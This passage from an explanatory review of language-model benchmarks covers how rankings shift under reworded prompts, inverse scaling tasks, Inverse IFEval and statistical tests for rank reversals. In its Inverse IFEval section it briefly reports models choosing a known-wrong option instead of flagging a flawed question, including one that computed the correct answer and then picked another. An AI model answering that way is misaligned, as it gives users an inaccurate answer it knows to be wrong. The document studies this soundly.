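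The 92.4% pools all six datasets, so it is weak evidence of how models rank within any one of them. In the scores that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues publish, about 87% of the variance in performance comes from differences between easy and hard datasets. The results deviate from the line with a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the models' performance on IMDB differs by only 2 points, so we can't use the line to identify the most consistent model there.

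Consistent answers can also be wrong. The performance scores are averages over the 24 versions, so the study has no default ranking to compare with an altered one. The researchers tested whether the paraphrase, noise, examples or temperature affected scores, and none of them explained more than about 0.5% of the variation. But that analysis did not include the model as a factor. If a paraphrase helped one model and hurt another by the same amount, the two effects would cancel out in the result, even though the models might have swapped ranks.

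Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a counterexample themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The line would predict a difference of about one point. With 100 questions, a gap of 22 points is too large to put down to chance. Someone choosing between the two models by accuracy would miss this difference in reliability.

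Results from Faghih and colleagues partly support the claim that better models are more consistent, even within a dataset. We ranked the 13 models by original accuracy and by the share of questions on which their results agreed across all wordings. The rank correlation (rho) between the two is 0.92 on GSM8k, 0.89 on TruthfulQA and 0.88 on MATH-500, but −0.21 on SimpleQA. Three of the four most consistent models on SimpleQA got less than 1% of the questions right. Two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, consistently declined to answer, much as the weakest models in Lunardi and colleagues consistently picked one option.

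Default accuracy is less closely linked to how much a model's score drops. Across the eight models in Romanou and colleagues' main comparison, default accuracy correlates with resistance to alteration at a rho of 0.67. Qwen 3 8B had the third-highest default accuracy but the second-largest average drop, because it had trouble with quotation marks. A rho of 0.67 is too high to support the paper's conclusion that average performance can't be used to infer robustness, though the conclusion is right about individual models.

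The two groups also differ over hard benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, and suggest that models had become so good at these benchmarks that only their sensitivity to wording still set them apart. That can't be right for GPQA if models like the nine in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study average 45% on it. A more likely reason is that a model unsure which of four options is correct may choose differently after a trivial change, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' account would predict.

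### Rewording the instruction instead of the question

Earlier evidence suggested that rankings were much less stable. Mizrahi and colleagues kept the questions the same but reworded the instruction telling the model what to do with them. An instruction applies to a whole task, so a model that misreads it can fail every question. They collected about 240 valid instructions per task for one benchmark and 175 for another, and tested up to 16 open models on 100 samples from each task.

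They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which summarises many rankings at once. If m instructions each rank n models, and R(i) is the sum of model i's ranks with mean R̄, then

W = 12 Σ(R(i) − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)].

W is 1 if all the instructions give the same ranking and approaches 0 as the rankings become unrelated. Without ties, the average rho over all pairs of instructions is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is almost exactly W for m = 240 instructions.

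On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so instructions with the same meaning gave only loosely related rankings. On 15 harder tasks, where every prompt included an example of the answer format, W was between 0.63 and 0.87. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions had a negative tau, meaning that more pairs of models switched order than kept it. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. But 240 instructions make 28,680 pairs, and the lowest tau among so many will be low even if most are high. Scores on 100 samples are also uncertain enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

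Many of these models could not reliably follow instructions. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first at 74% when each used its best instruction, but they averaged 17% and 15% across all instructions. OpenAI's models of the time could be just as erratic. Replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 8% to 85%. Failures on this scale explain why the rankings changed so much more than in the later studies, where a paraphrase lowered most strong models' scores by a few points at most.

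Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product compare each model's score with its own best instruction, and confirm those scores on new samples. If the wording will vary, they recommend the average score over many instructions. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three by either measure.

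Rankings can still be fragile when one instruction applies to the whole test. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) finds this for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds it for automatic judges. In the second study, rewording only the judge's prompt produced rankings of four models with an average tau of just 0.18 on a question-answering task.

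## Tasks and instructions that go against learned habits

Rewording a question usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, but some tasks require a response that training has made unlikely, such as a famous quotation with a new ending or a deliberately wrong answer. A model that has learned the usual response more thoroughly may do worse on these tasks, so training that raises its score on the standard version of a task could lower its score on an altered version. Wu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why GPT-4 fell to last place on the compass task.

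### A contest for tasks that larger models do worse

Language models generally improve as developers make them larger and train them on more text. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest they ran to find examples.

Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case a task only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also hired workers to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, to confirm that the official answers were right. Without this check, an entrant could produce inverse scaling by swapping the labels on true-or-false questions.

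The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes. None won a larger prize, partly because many entrants had not shown that failing their task would matter in practice. Most of the models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so the results provide little direct evidence about today's assistants.

One winning task, Memo Trap, tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with memorized text. A typical prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model is correct if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than the familiar ending, "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as size increased. GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model and below the 50% expected from guessing.

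Another winning task, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. In one question, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that uses the usual meaning will answer 3. The results were noisier than on Memo Trap, but the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above 50%, while the largest model scored 50% or less in more than half of the families.

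The tasks had no matched default versions, so nobody can calculate a drop in score. Model size is a rough substitute for the default score, because the larger models in a family usually lead on standard benchmarks. A buyer who picked the largest model in a family would have picked one of the worst for Redefine.

### Four possible causes

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. They offer this explanation for four of the tasks, including Memo Trap and Redefine, and propose three other causes for the remaining seven:

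- **Imitating human mistakes.** In one task, John has a dog if he has a pet, and he has no dog. The model must judge whether it follows that he has no pet. It does, but people often get this kind of inference wrong, and a model that predicts human text well may reproduce the error.
- **Doing an easier task that resembles the real one.** Asked to complete "A beagle is not a type of", small models guess between "dog" and "pigeon". Larger ones connect beagles with dogs but miss the "not", and so do worse than guessing.
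- **Following an accidental pattern in the worked examples.** One prompt gives examples of bets in which every good bet wins and every bad one loses. It then asks about a bad bet that happened to win. A larger model is more likely to pick up the pattern and judge the bet by its outcome.

These explanations are hypotheses, and a task can fit more than one. They also lead to different expectations. A model that does the easier task instead of the harder one should eventually be able to do the harder one. McKenzie and colleagues find it more difficult to predict what happens when the prompt contradicts memorized text. Larger models might learn when to trust the prompt, or their memory might become even stronger.

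*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a programming test that swaps the names of two built-in Python functions, so that "len" prints a value and "print" returns its length. Large models tended to use the names in their ordinary sense, which was now wrong, and this tendency increased with model size. But not every changed programming rule has this effect. In ThonPy, the Python dialect in which indexing starts at one, the models with higher default scores still scored higher.

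### When the trend turns upward again

The largest models in the contest had up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, accuracy fell and then rose as the models grew, which is called U-shaped scaling, and on one it rose throughout.

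These are PaLM's accuracies in per cent on the two tasks described above, with three kinds of prompt:

| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, no example | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, one example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap, one example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine, no example | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
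| Redefine, one example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Redefine, one example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

Memo Trap counts as U-shaped, meaning that performance falls and then rises as models get larger. But the largest model still did worse on it than the smallest, and worse than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues raise the same objection about three of the six tasks. Wei and colleagues agree that a rise in performance does not mean a model has solved the task.

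The prompt had a larger effect than the upturn. On Redefine without an example, ranking the models by accuracy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by size (Kendall's tau of −1). With an example that includes reasoning, the two rankings match (tau of 1). Part of this change comes from the smallest model, which had trouble writing out its reasoning and lost over 20 points. But the largest model gained 27 points, and most of that gain came from the example alone, without the reasoning.

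To explain the U shape, Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model can do neither the real task nor an easier distracting one, a medium-sized model can do only the distracting one, and a large model can ignore the distraction. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. It fits the beagle question better than Redefine, where the smallest PaLM scored 71.5%, well above guessing. Small models may simply be more likely to repeat a number that has just appeared in the prompt.

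A dip in accuracy as models get larger can also come from variation between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small networks many times on a counting task. Average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider, but among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, it rose steadily. The average dipped because fewer runs reached 50%. Developers usually train a large language model only once at each size, so a low score at one size could partly reflect an unlucky run.

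McKenzie and colleagues also received GPT-4's results on five of the tasks. The model was nearly perfect on the inference about John's pet and on simple algebra problems, and did well on a task about choosing useful information. Its results were mixed on breaking a repetitive pattern, and it failed Memo Trap. GPT-4 had therefore overcome some of the habits that hurt its less capable predecessors, but not the habit of completing famous quotations.

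### Instructions that conflict with fine-tuning

Habits can also come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one of the contest's tasks, models had to copy a sentence without correcting its mistakes. On this task, inverse scaling was stronger in two model families that developers had fine-tuned to be helpful, even though this training should have made them better at following instructions.

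Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, test such habits directly. (They work mostly at ByteDance and are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built GSM1k.) They listed conventions that human annotators follow when they write model answers for fine-tuning, such as using tidy formatting and getting the facts right. Then they reversed each convention to get eight types of instruction:

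- noticing that a question is flawed
- writing text with a set number of mistakes
- writing code without comments
- giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks
- answering some questions wrongly on purpose
- answering a simple question that resembles a classic puzzle
- following instructions that change partway through the prompt
- answering from a passage that contradicts known facts

Specialists wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and people reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

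In a question of the first type, one workshop assembles 36 televisions a day and another assembles 40, and the model must calculate how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 76 × 20 = 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A model should point out that none is correct. On a similar question about the weight of a cup, Claude Opus 4 calculated the right answer, 75 grams, and found that it was not among the options. It then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". The prompts for these questions don't include permission to reject the options, so a low score may reflect a different guess about what the user wants.

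In the fifth type of question, the model must answer ten easy questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system and who wrote *Hamlet*, and get exactly five right. This is hard only for a model that can't deliberately give wrong answers or that loses count.

Some failures on the benchmark don't come from habit. One instruction asks for three sentences with one, two and three typos. Claude Opus 4 put four typos in the last sentence, so it could depart from correct spelling but miscounted the typos. The researchers don't separate such errors from habitual ones, whereas Huang and colleagues tried to identify which errors in maths came from remembered solution methods.

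### How the researchers checked the graders

Language models also marked the answers. To check the marking, Zhang and colleagues collected two model responses to each question and had human experts verify the correct marks. The first judge model agreed with the experts on 88% of responses. The researchers then chose the most accurate judge for each type of instruction, adjusted the information it was given and added marking examples to its prompt. Agreement rose to 98% overall and to at least 97.6% for every type.

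The judges' true accuracy may be somewhat lower if they were chosen using the same responses as the final check. Seven of the eight types were marked by models that were also being tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, marked the deliberately wrong answers, including its own. A judge that favours its own style could change the ranking.

### Ranks on IFEval and Inverse IFEval

IFEval is a widely used benchmark of 541 English prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Zhang and colleagues compare how IFEval and Inverse IFEval rank models. Their text mentions 15 models, but their chart of ranks shows the 13 below. The scores are averages of the published English and Chinese results.

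| Model | IFEval rank | Inverse IFEval rank | Change | Inverse IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 2 | 0 | 72.5 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 5 | −2 | 67.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 9 | −5 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 5 | 3 | +2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 5 | 13 | −8 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4, no thinking | 7 | 10 | −3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4 | +4 | 68.6 |
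| Kimi K2 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 10 | 8 | +2 | 62.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 11 | 7 | +4 | 62.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6, thinking | 12 | 6 | +6 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13 | 11 | +2 | 53.5 |

The researchers give no rank correlation, but the ranks in the table yield a Spearman's rho of 0.47 and a Kendall's tau of 0.34, and 25 of the 76 untied pairs change order. Agreement is much weaker than on most of the rewritten maths and general-knowledge benchmarks. IFEval scores still identified the top two models but were a poor guide to how the rest ranked.

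Qwen3 235B Instruct, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4 (without thinking) answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. All three fall in the ranking, and 15 of the 25 reversed pairs include at least one of them. Among the other ten models, rho rises to 0.71 and tau to 0.56.

gpt-oss-120b fell to ninth place, only 0.4 points behind seventh, because it did poorly on questions that ask for a deliberately wrong answer. It scored 33% on them in English and 14% in Chinese, while o3 scored 79% and 88%. These questions make up 18% of the benchmark. Without them, gpt-oss-120b would average 71% and come second to o3 among the 12 models with published scores by type. Its rank therefore reflects one strong habit, or perhaps a deliberate policy of its developer, and a buyer who never needs false answers could ignore it.

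(One published total seems to be wrong. The first version, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), gave DeepSeek V3.1 a score of 0 for deliberately wrong answers in English. The later version changes this to 28.7 but leaves the English total at 34.4. The corrected total would be about 39.7, enough to move the model past DeepSeek V3, though neither model is in the comparison with IFEval.)

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that IFEval does not contain ordinary versions of the same questions. Its tasks and marking method are different, and it covers only one language. Any of these differences could change the ranking. Even two standard benchmarks can rank models differently. A better test would pair each unusual instruction with its ordinary counterpart, for example by asking for the same program with and without comments.

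### How memory can reverse a ranking

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when a habit changes the order. It starts from the formula for contamination on GSM8k. If a model answers a share m of default questions correctly from memory and the rest with general skill g, its default score is

m + (1 − m)g.

Now change the rule so that the memorized answers are wrong. If the model still gives them, it can only get the other questions right, and its altered score is

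(1 − m)g.

A hypothetical model A with skill g = 0.8 and memorization m = 0.6 scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92% by default and 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% after the change. Model B is less skilled (g = 0.7) but has memorized much less (m = 0.1), and it scores 73% by default and 63% after the change. A leads by 19 points on the default questions and trails by 31 on the altered ones, although it is the more skilled model.

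If both models can use skill instead of memory on every altered question, A scores 80% and B scores 70%. A still drops more than B, by 12 points compared with 3, but it remains ahead. The same happens when a contaminated model is tested on new problems such as those in GSM1k.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If a model suppresses its memory on a share c of the memorized questions, its altered score is g[1 − m(1 − c)]. When c is the same for A and B, A stays ahead only if c is above about 76%. So a model that relies heavily on memory has to suppress it on most memorized questions to keep a default lead like A's.

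The model can also produce inverse and U-shaped scaling. A small model with g = 0.6 and m = 0.1 would score 54% on altered questions, while a larger one with g = 0.8 and m = 0.5 would score 40%. A still larger model with the same g and m as the second would score 64% if it suppressed 60% of its memories.

Scores below chance are the best sign that memorized text is interfering with the task. On a question with two options, a model with no relevant skill should still get about half right. The PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored 31% on the 936 questions in Memo Trap, which would be unlikely for an unskilled model without a habit of completing familiar phrases. Suppose the model answered wrongly whenever the familiar ending overrode the instruction. If it got half of the other questions right, the override happened on 38% of all questions, and if it got all of the others right, on 69%.

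This simplified illustration assumes that the altered questions are otherwise no harder, that memory is independent of skill, and that a model has one fixed rate of suppression. The results by type on Inverse IFEval contradict the last assumption.

### Whether reasoning models suppress their habits

Thinking before answering could in principle help a model discard a habitual response. Zhang and colleagues propose that it helps a model plan around an unusual instruction and check a draft against it. The most direct comparison in their chart of ranks is between Claude Opus 4 with and without thinking. Thinking moved it from seventh to fifth place on IFEval, but from tenth to third on Inverse IFEval. The gain on Inverse IFEval was at least 8 points, judging by the scores of the models ranked next to the version without thinking.

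The Qwen3 235B models show which habits changed. One version answers directly and the other thinks first, but they also had different training, so thinking may not account for the whole difference. Scores are in per cent, averaged over English and Chinese:

| Type of instruction | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21 | 77 |
| Text with set mistakes | 31 | 64 |
| Unusual formatting | 30 | 63 |
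| Passage that contradicts facts | 51 | 68 |
| Instructions that change partway | 57 | 73 |
| Code without comments | 78 | 81 |
| Simple question that resembles a puzzle | 52 | 52 |
| Flawed question | 40 | 11 |

The thinking version did much better at making mistakes on request and avoiding its usual formatting. It also did better with passages that contradict known facts, the type closest to Redefine. But it was far more likely to pick an option when every option was wrong. The smaller Qwen3 pair and DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models show the same decline on flawed questions. Training that rewards correct final answers might teach a model to always give one, though Zhang and colleagues do not test this. The decline is not inevitable, since o3 and gpt-oss-120b also think first and score between 56% and 66% on these questions.

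Thinking may also help for reasons unrelated to habit. A model that has to produce exactly five correct answers or six typos can use its reasoning to count. Higher scores on the contradictory passages, where the model only has to find an answer in the text, are therefore stronger evidence that thinking helps a model suppress habits.

Models don't always fall back on learned habits. When each of five models answered every question 32 times and only the best attempt counted, four of them approached or passed 90%. Marking errors also inflate best-of-32 scores. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of bad answers at random, a question that a model always failed would still have a 48% chance of being passed at least once.

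Longer reasoning doesn't seem to bring back the old failures. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and found that accuracy hardly declined as they reasoned for longer. However, longer reasoning did make models worse on other tasks, which were built to produce this effect.

Models from late 2025 and early 2026 have improved only slightly on Inverse IFEval. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page reports 80.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 78.9% for its own Seed2.0 Pro, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3% for GPT-5.2. If the marking was the same as in the original study, Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points above its predecessor, while GPT-5.2 scored 4 points below the older o3. GPT-5.2 also scored 2.5 points below the smaller GPT-5 mini, a gap small enough to be chance, although it beats GPT-5 mini on most of the science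 and maths benchmarks in the same table.

The table also lists the same nine models' scores on three ordinary instruction-following benchmarks. The rank correlations with Inverse IFEval, calculated from these scores, are 0.82 for MultiChallenge, 0.45 for COLLIE and 0.28 for MARS-Bench. Nine models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but a buyer who expects unusual instructions could reach quite different conclusions depending on which standard benchmark they consult.

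## Telling a real reversal from noise and unequal preparation

Many of the models that switched rank in these studies were only a few points apart, and chance can easily produce a gap of that size. Suppose two models each answer 500 default questions and 500 altered ones. Model A scores 85% on the default questions and 70% on the altered ones, while model B scores 82% and 73%. The ranking flips, with A going from 3 points ahead to 3 points behind.

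The 500 questions are a sample of those a tester could have asked, so the scores are uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for this uncertainty. (This Miller works at Anthropic and is not the Miller of the image studies.) A score of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 points for A's 85%. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors.

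By that formula, A's 3-point lead under default conditions has a standard error of 2.3 points. Two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more about one time in five. B's 3-point lead on the altered questions has a standard error of 2.9 points. A dropped by 15 points and B by 9, a difference of 6 points with a standard error of 3.7. By convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. None of these three differences is that large.

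### Comparing answers to the same questions

Those calculations treat the models' scores as if they came from different sets of questions. If both models answered the same questions, a tester can measure the gap between them more precisely, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. When a set happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, but the gap changes much less.

Suppose that on the default set both models are right on 385 questions, only A is right on 40, only B is right on 25, and both are wrong on 50. The 435 questions on which they agree don't affect the gap. If b is the share of questions that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right, the standard error of A's lead is

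√{[b + c − (b − c)²]/n}.

Here b is 0.08 and c is 0.05, so the standard error falls from 2.3 points to 1.6. If only A is right on 45 questions in the altered set and only B is right on 60, the standard error for that set falls from 2.9 points to 2.0.

| | A | B | Difference | Standard error, independent | Standard error, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default score | 85 | 82 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
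| Altered score | 70 | 73 | −3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Drop | 15 | 9 | 6 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

These counts are invented but realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. A reader who has only the published percentages can therefore use one model's standard error as a rough estimate of the paired one, although Wang tested this only on benchmarks that score correctness.

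Asking each question several times and averaging the results can reduce the error further, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang calls this variation prediction noise, and calls the uncertainty from the choice of questions data noise. Averaging reduces only prediction noise, but on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the standard error from prediction noise was typically more than twice that from data noise. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must be about 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

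Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the model always give the same answer, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging can't remove.

### Why unequal drops are not enough

With paired answers, the 6-point difference in drops is 2.3 standard errors from zero (p = 0.02), so the change hurt A more than B. But that doesn't show that their ranking reversed, since A might have been no better than B before the change, or might still be as good as B after it.

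To establish an inversion, a tester has to show that A's lead under the default conditions and B's lead under the altered ones are both real. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Each lead gets its own one-sided test, and the inversion is significant at the 5% level only if both leads are more than 1.645 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. The inversion's p-value is the larger of the two. In the example, the default lead passes (p = 0.03) but the altered one does not (p = 0.07), so the tester can conclude that the two scores dropped by different amounts, but not that the ranking inverted.

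Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap of a given size. In his example, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. With the one-sided threshold and the paired errors above, detecting A's default lead would take about 890 questions, and detecting B's altered lead about 1,440. Many altered benchmarks have far fewer questions than that.

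The same test works on reversals from the earlier sections. These figures come from the models' overall scores alone, so they use the larger, unpaired standard errors:

| Pair and change | Default lead | In standard errors | Altered lead | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 / PaLM-2, changed compass axes | 14.0 | 3.6 | −40.5 | −6.3 |
| MetaMath 13B / MAmmoTH2 8B, simple edits to MATH | 8.2 | 2.6 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
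| Math-Shepherd 7B / DBRX, new problems, alternative prompt | 6.4 | 3.8 | −4.0 | −2.1 |
| NuminaMath 7B / Claude 3 Opus, hard edits to MATH | 1.8 | 0.4 | −9.3 | −2.7 |

The first three pass. NuminaMath fails because it led Claude 3 Opus by only five problems on the originals, too few to show that it was better there, although Claude 3 Opus was clearly better on the hard edits.

### Searching through many pairs

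The four pairs in the table are there because they changed places, which makes the evidence for each reversal look stronger than it is. The 18 models in MATH-Perturb form 153 pairs, and a few of those can pass a 5% test by chance. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 would still pass after a correction for all the pairs in Wu and colleagues' study. MetaMath and Math-Shepherd would not pass after the same correction in their study, though they might if the test compared the two models' answers question by question. Counts of changed rankings, such as the 63% in *Brittlebench*, include any swaps that occurred by chance.

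*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) applies the two-lead test with a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It compares six models across eight languages. Seven of the 15 model pairs change order between languages, and all seven reversals remain significant after the correction. GPT-4o, for example, leads GPT-5.4 by 35.6 points in English and trails it by 11.3 in Spanish. But for each model pair, the test uses the two languages with the strongest reversal. Correcting for 15 model pairs does not by itself account for selecting those languages from 28 possible pairs.

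A tester can also measure how often models change places when nothing important has changed. *RankShift* (2026) does this for 16 models that convert documents into text. The models' order on a page depends partly on how the scoring program matches their output to the correct text. About 16.7% of the orders reversed between similar matching methods. The study treats this rate as the normal level of noise and tests whether very different methods produce significantly more reversals. RolmOCR rose eleven places between two very different methods.

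*PerfArena* (2026) tests whole rankings by shuffling labels. It ranks 13 models by the performance of their code in each of seven programming languages and calculates the average Kendall's tau between these rankings. It then shuffles the language labels within each problem and recalculates tau. If the real tau is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, the language affects the ranking. A tester could do the same with default and altered versions of each problem by swapping their labels at random.

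Many altered benchmarks, such as *GSM-Symbolic*, contain several versions of each question, and these are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The usual remedy is to resample questions while keeping all versions of each one together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases.

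### When the default ranking may be the faulty one

Even a significant inversion doesn't show which of the two rankings to trust. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark's own wording can distort its scores. They write a model's score on question i as

score = θ(i) + s(x(i)) + ε(i),

where θ(i) is the model's average success over all natural wordings of the question, s(x(i)) is the shift caused by the wording x(i) that the benchmark happens to use, and ε(i) is random error. If every question's wording were an independent draw from the natural ones, the shifts would tend to cancel out. But the same few people usually write all the questions in a similar style, so the shifts can add up and favour one model over another.

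One study tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, with 20 rewordings of each question. Scores on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 points, and whether they were higher or lower depended on the model and the task.

One task has 146 questions about how a typical person would judge cause and intention. With the original wording, the middle-sized Qwen model beat the largest, and the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters beat the one with 4 billion. When Jo and Wilson averaged over the rewordings, the larger model in each pair scored higher. A tester who trusted the original ranking would have concluded that the smaller models lacked robustness, when the original wording may have inflated their scores.

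Model size is only indirect evidence for this reading, since larger models do worse on some tasks. The two swaps are also just examples from 168 comparisons (21 pairs of models on each of eight tasks), and 146 questions is a small sample. Averaging narrowed the confidence intervals, and on a task about sarcasm it separated two Qwen models that had been hard to tell apart. The averaged ranking is therefore probably the better measured of the two. Jo and Wilson still treat it as a check on stability, not as the true ranking, because nobody knows how often people use each wording.

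### A high correlation with swaps in the middle

*RehearsalBench* ranks 12 models on a standard test using simulated banks and again under changed conditions, which are 33 real changes in organisations. The two rankings agree with a rho of 0.92. Shuffling the models' real-change scores 10,000 times gave a p-value of 0.0002, so the agreement is very unlikely to be luck. Its strength is less certain, because resampling the real changes gives a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out the two changes at one US bank lowers rho to 0.73.

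The evidence about individual models is much weaker. A test of whether the models' scores on the real changes differ at all gave p = 0.07. The two results are compatible because many small differences, mostly in the expected direction, can together be strong evidence about the whole order even if no single difference is reliable.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from second place on the benchmark to fifth on the real changes. It had led GPT-6.1 Sol by only 74.2% to 73.7% on the benchmark, and its score on the real changes was also close to those of the models ranked next to it. Three models overtook Sonnet, but these scores don't establish that any of them is better at predicting the effects of real changes.

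The swaps also barely reduced the benchmark's overall usefulness. The benchmark put 89% of the 66 pairs of models in the same order as the real changes did, so about seven pairs switched. Ranking the models by price would have ordered 67% of the pairs correctly. A buyer could safely use the benchmark to avoid the weakest models but would need more data to choose among those in the middle.

### Giving every model the same practice

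A statistically solid reversal can still be weak evidence of which model is more capable. One model may have trained on many problems like those in the default test, while the other did not. Contamination is the extreme case, but ordinary training on similar problems can also produce a reversal.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove this difference by fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same data, tried the same three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

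With the extra training, the average tau between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Between the two maths benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The largest outlier was NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

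Zhang and colleagues also checked how much of the disagreement was noise by counting two models as tied unless the gap between them was significant. With ties counted this way, the average tau was 0.58 without the extra training and 0.77 with it. Allowing for chance raised agreement only slightly, but equal training raised it a lot.

Fine-tuning might have created the agreement instead of revealing it, for example by making the models more alike. The researchers found some evidence against this by measuring how well each model predicted text from 2025, written after the models' release. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average tau of 0.78). For instruction-trained models, tau was only 0.51, so the evidence is weaker for the kind of model that most people use. The range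 of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, also makes high agreement easier to reach, though both comparisons used the same models.

### What equal training could reveal about a flip

Zhang and colleagues compared different benchmarks and not default and altered versions of one task. But their method suggests a way to find out why two models changed places. In the example at the start of this section, A leads by 3 points and then trails by 3. Even if both leads are real, at least two explanations fit:

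- B is 3 points better when both have had the same practice, but A's practice on default questions is worth 6 points more than B's.
- A is 3 points better when both have had the same practice, but B's practice on the altered questions is worth 6 points more than A's.

The scores are identical in the two cases, but the better model is different. If the tester trains both models equally on each version before testing them on it, B should lead on both versions in the first case and A in the second. If one model still leads on one version and the other model on the other, the cause is probably something other than practice, such as a method that works well for one version and badly for the other.

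MetaMath looks like an example of the first case, because its lead over MAmmoTH2 came entirely from problems that developers may use for training. The compass reversal might be an example of the second, if PaLM-2 had seen more text in which north points up. Nobody outside the companies can test this by retraining the original models.

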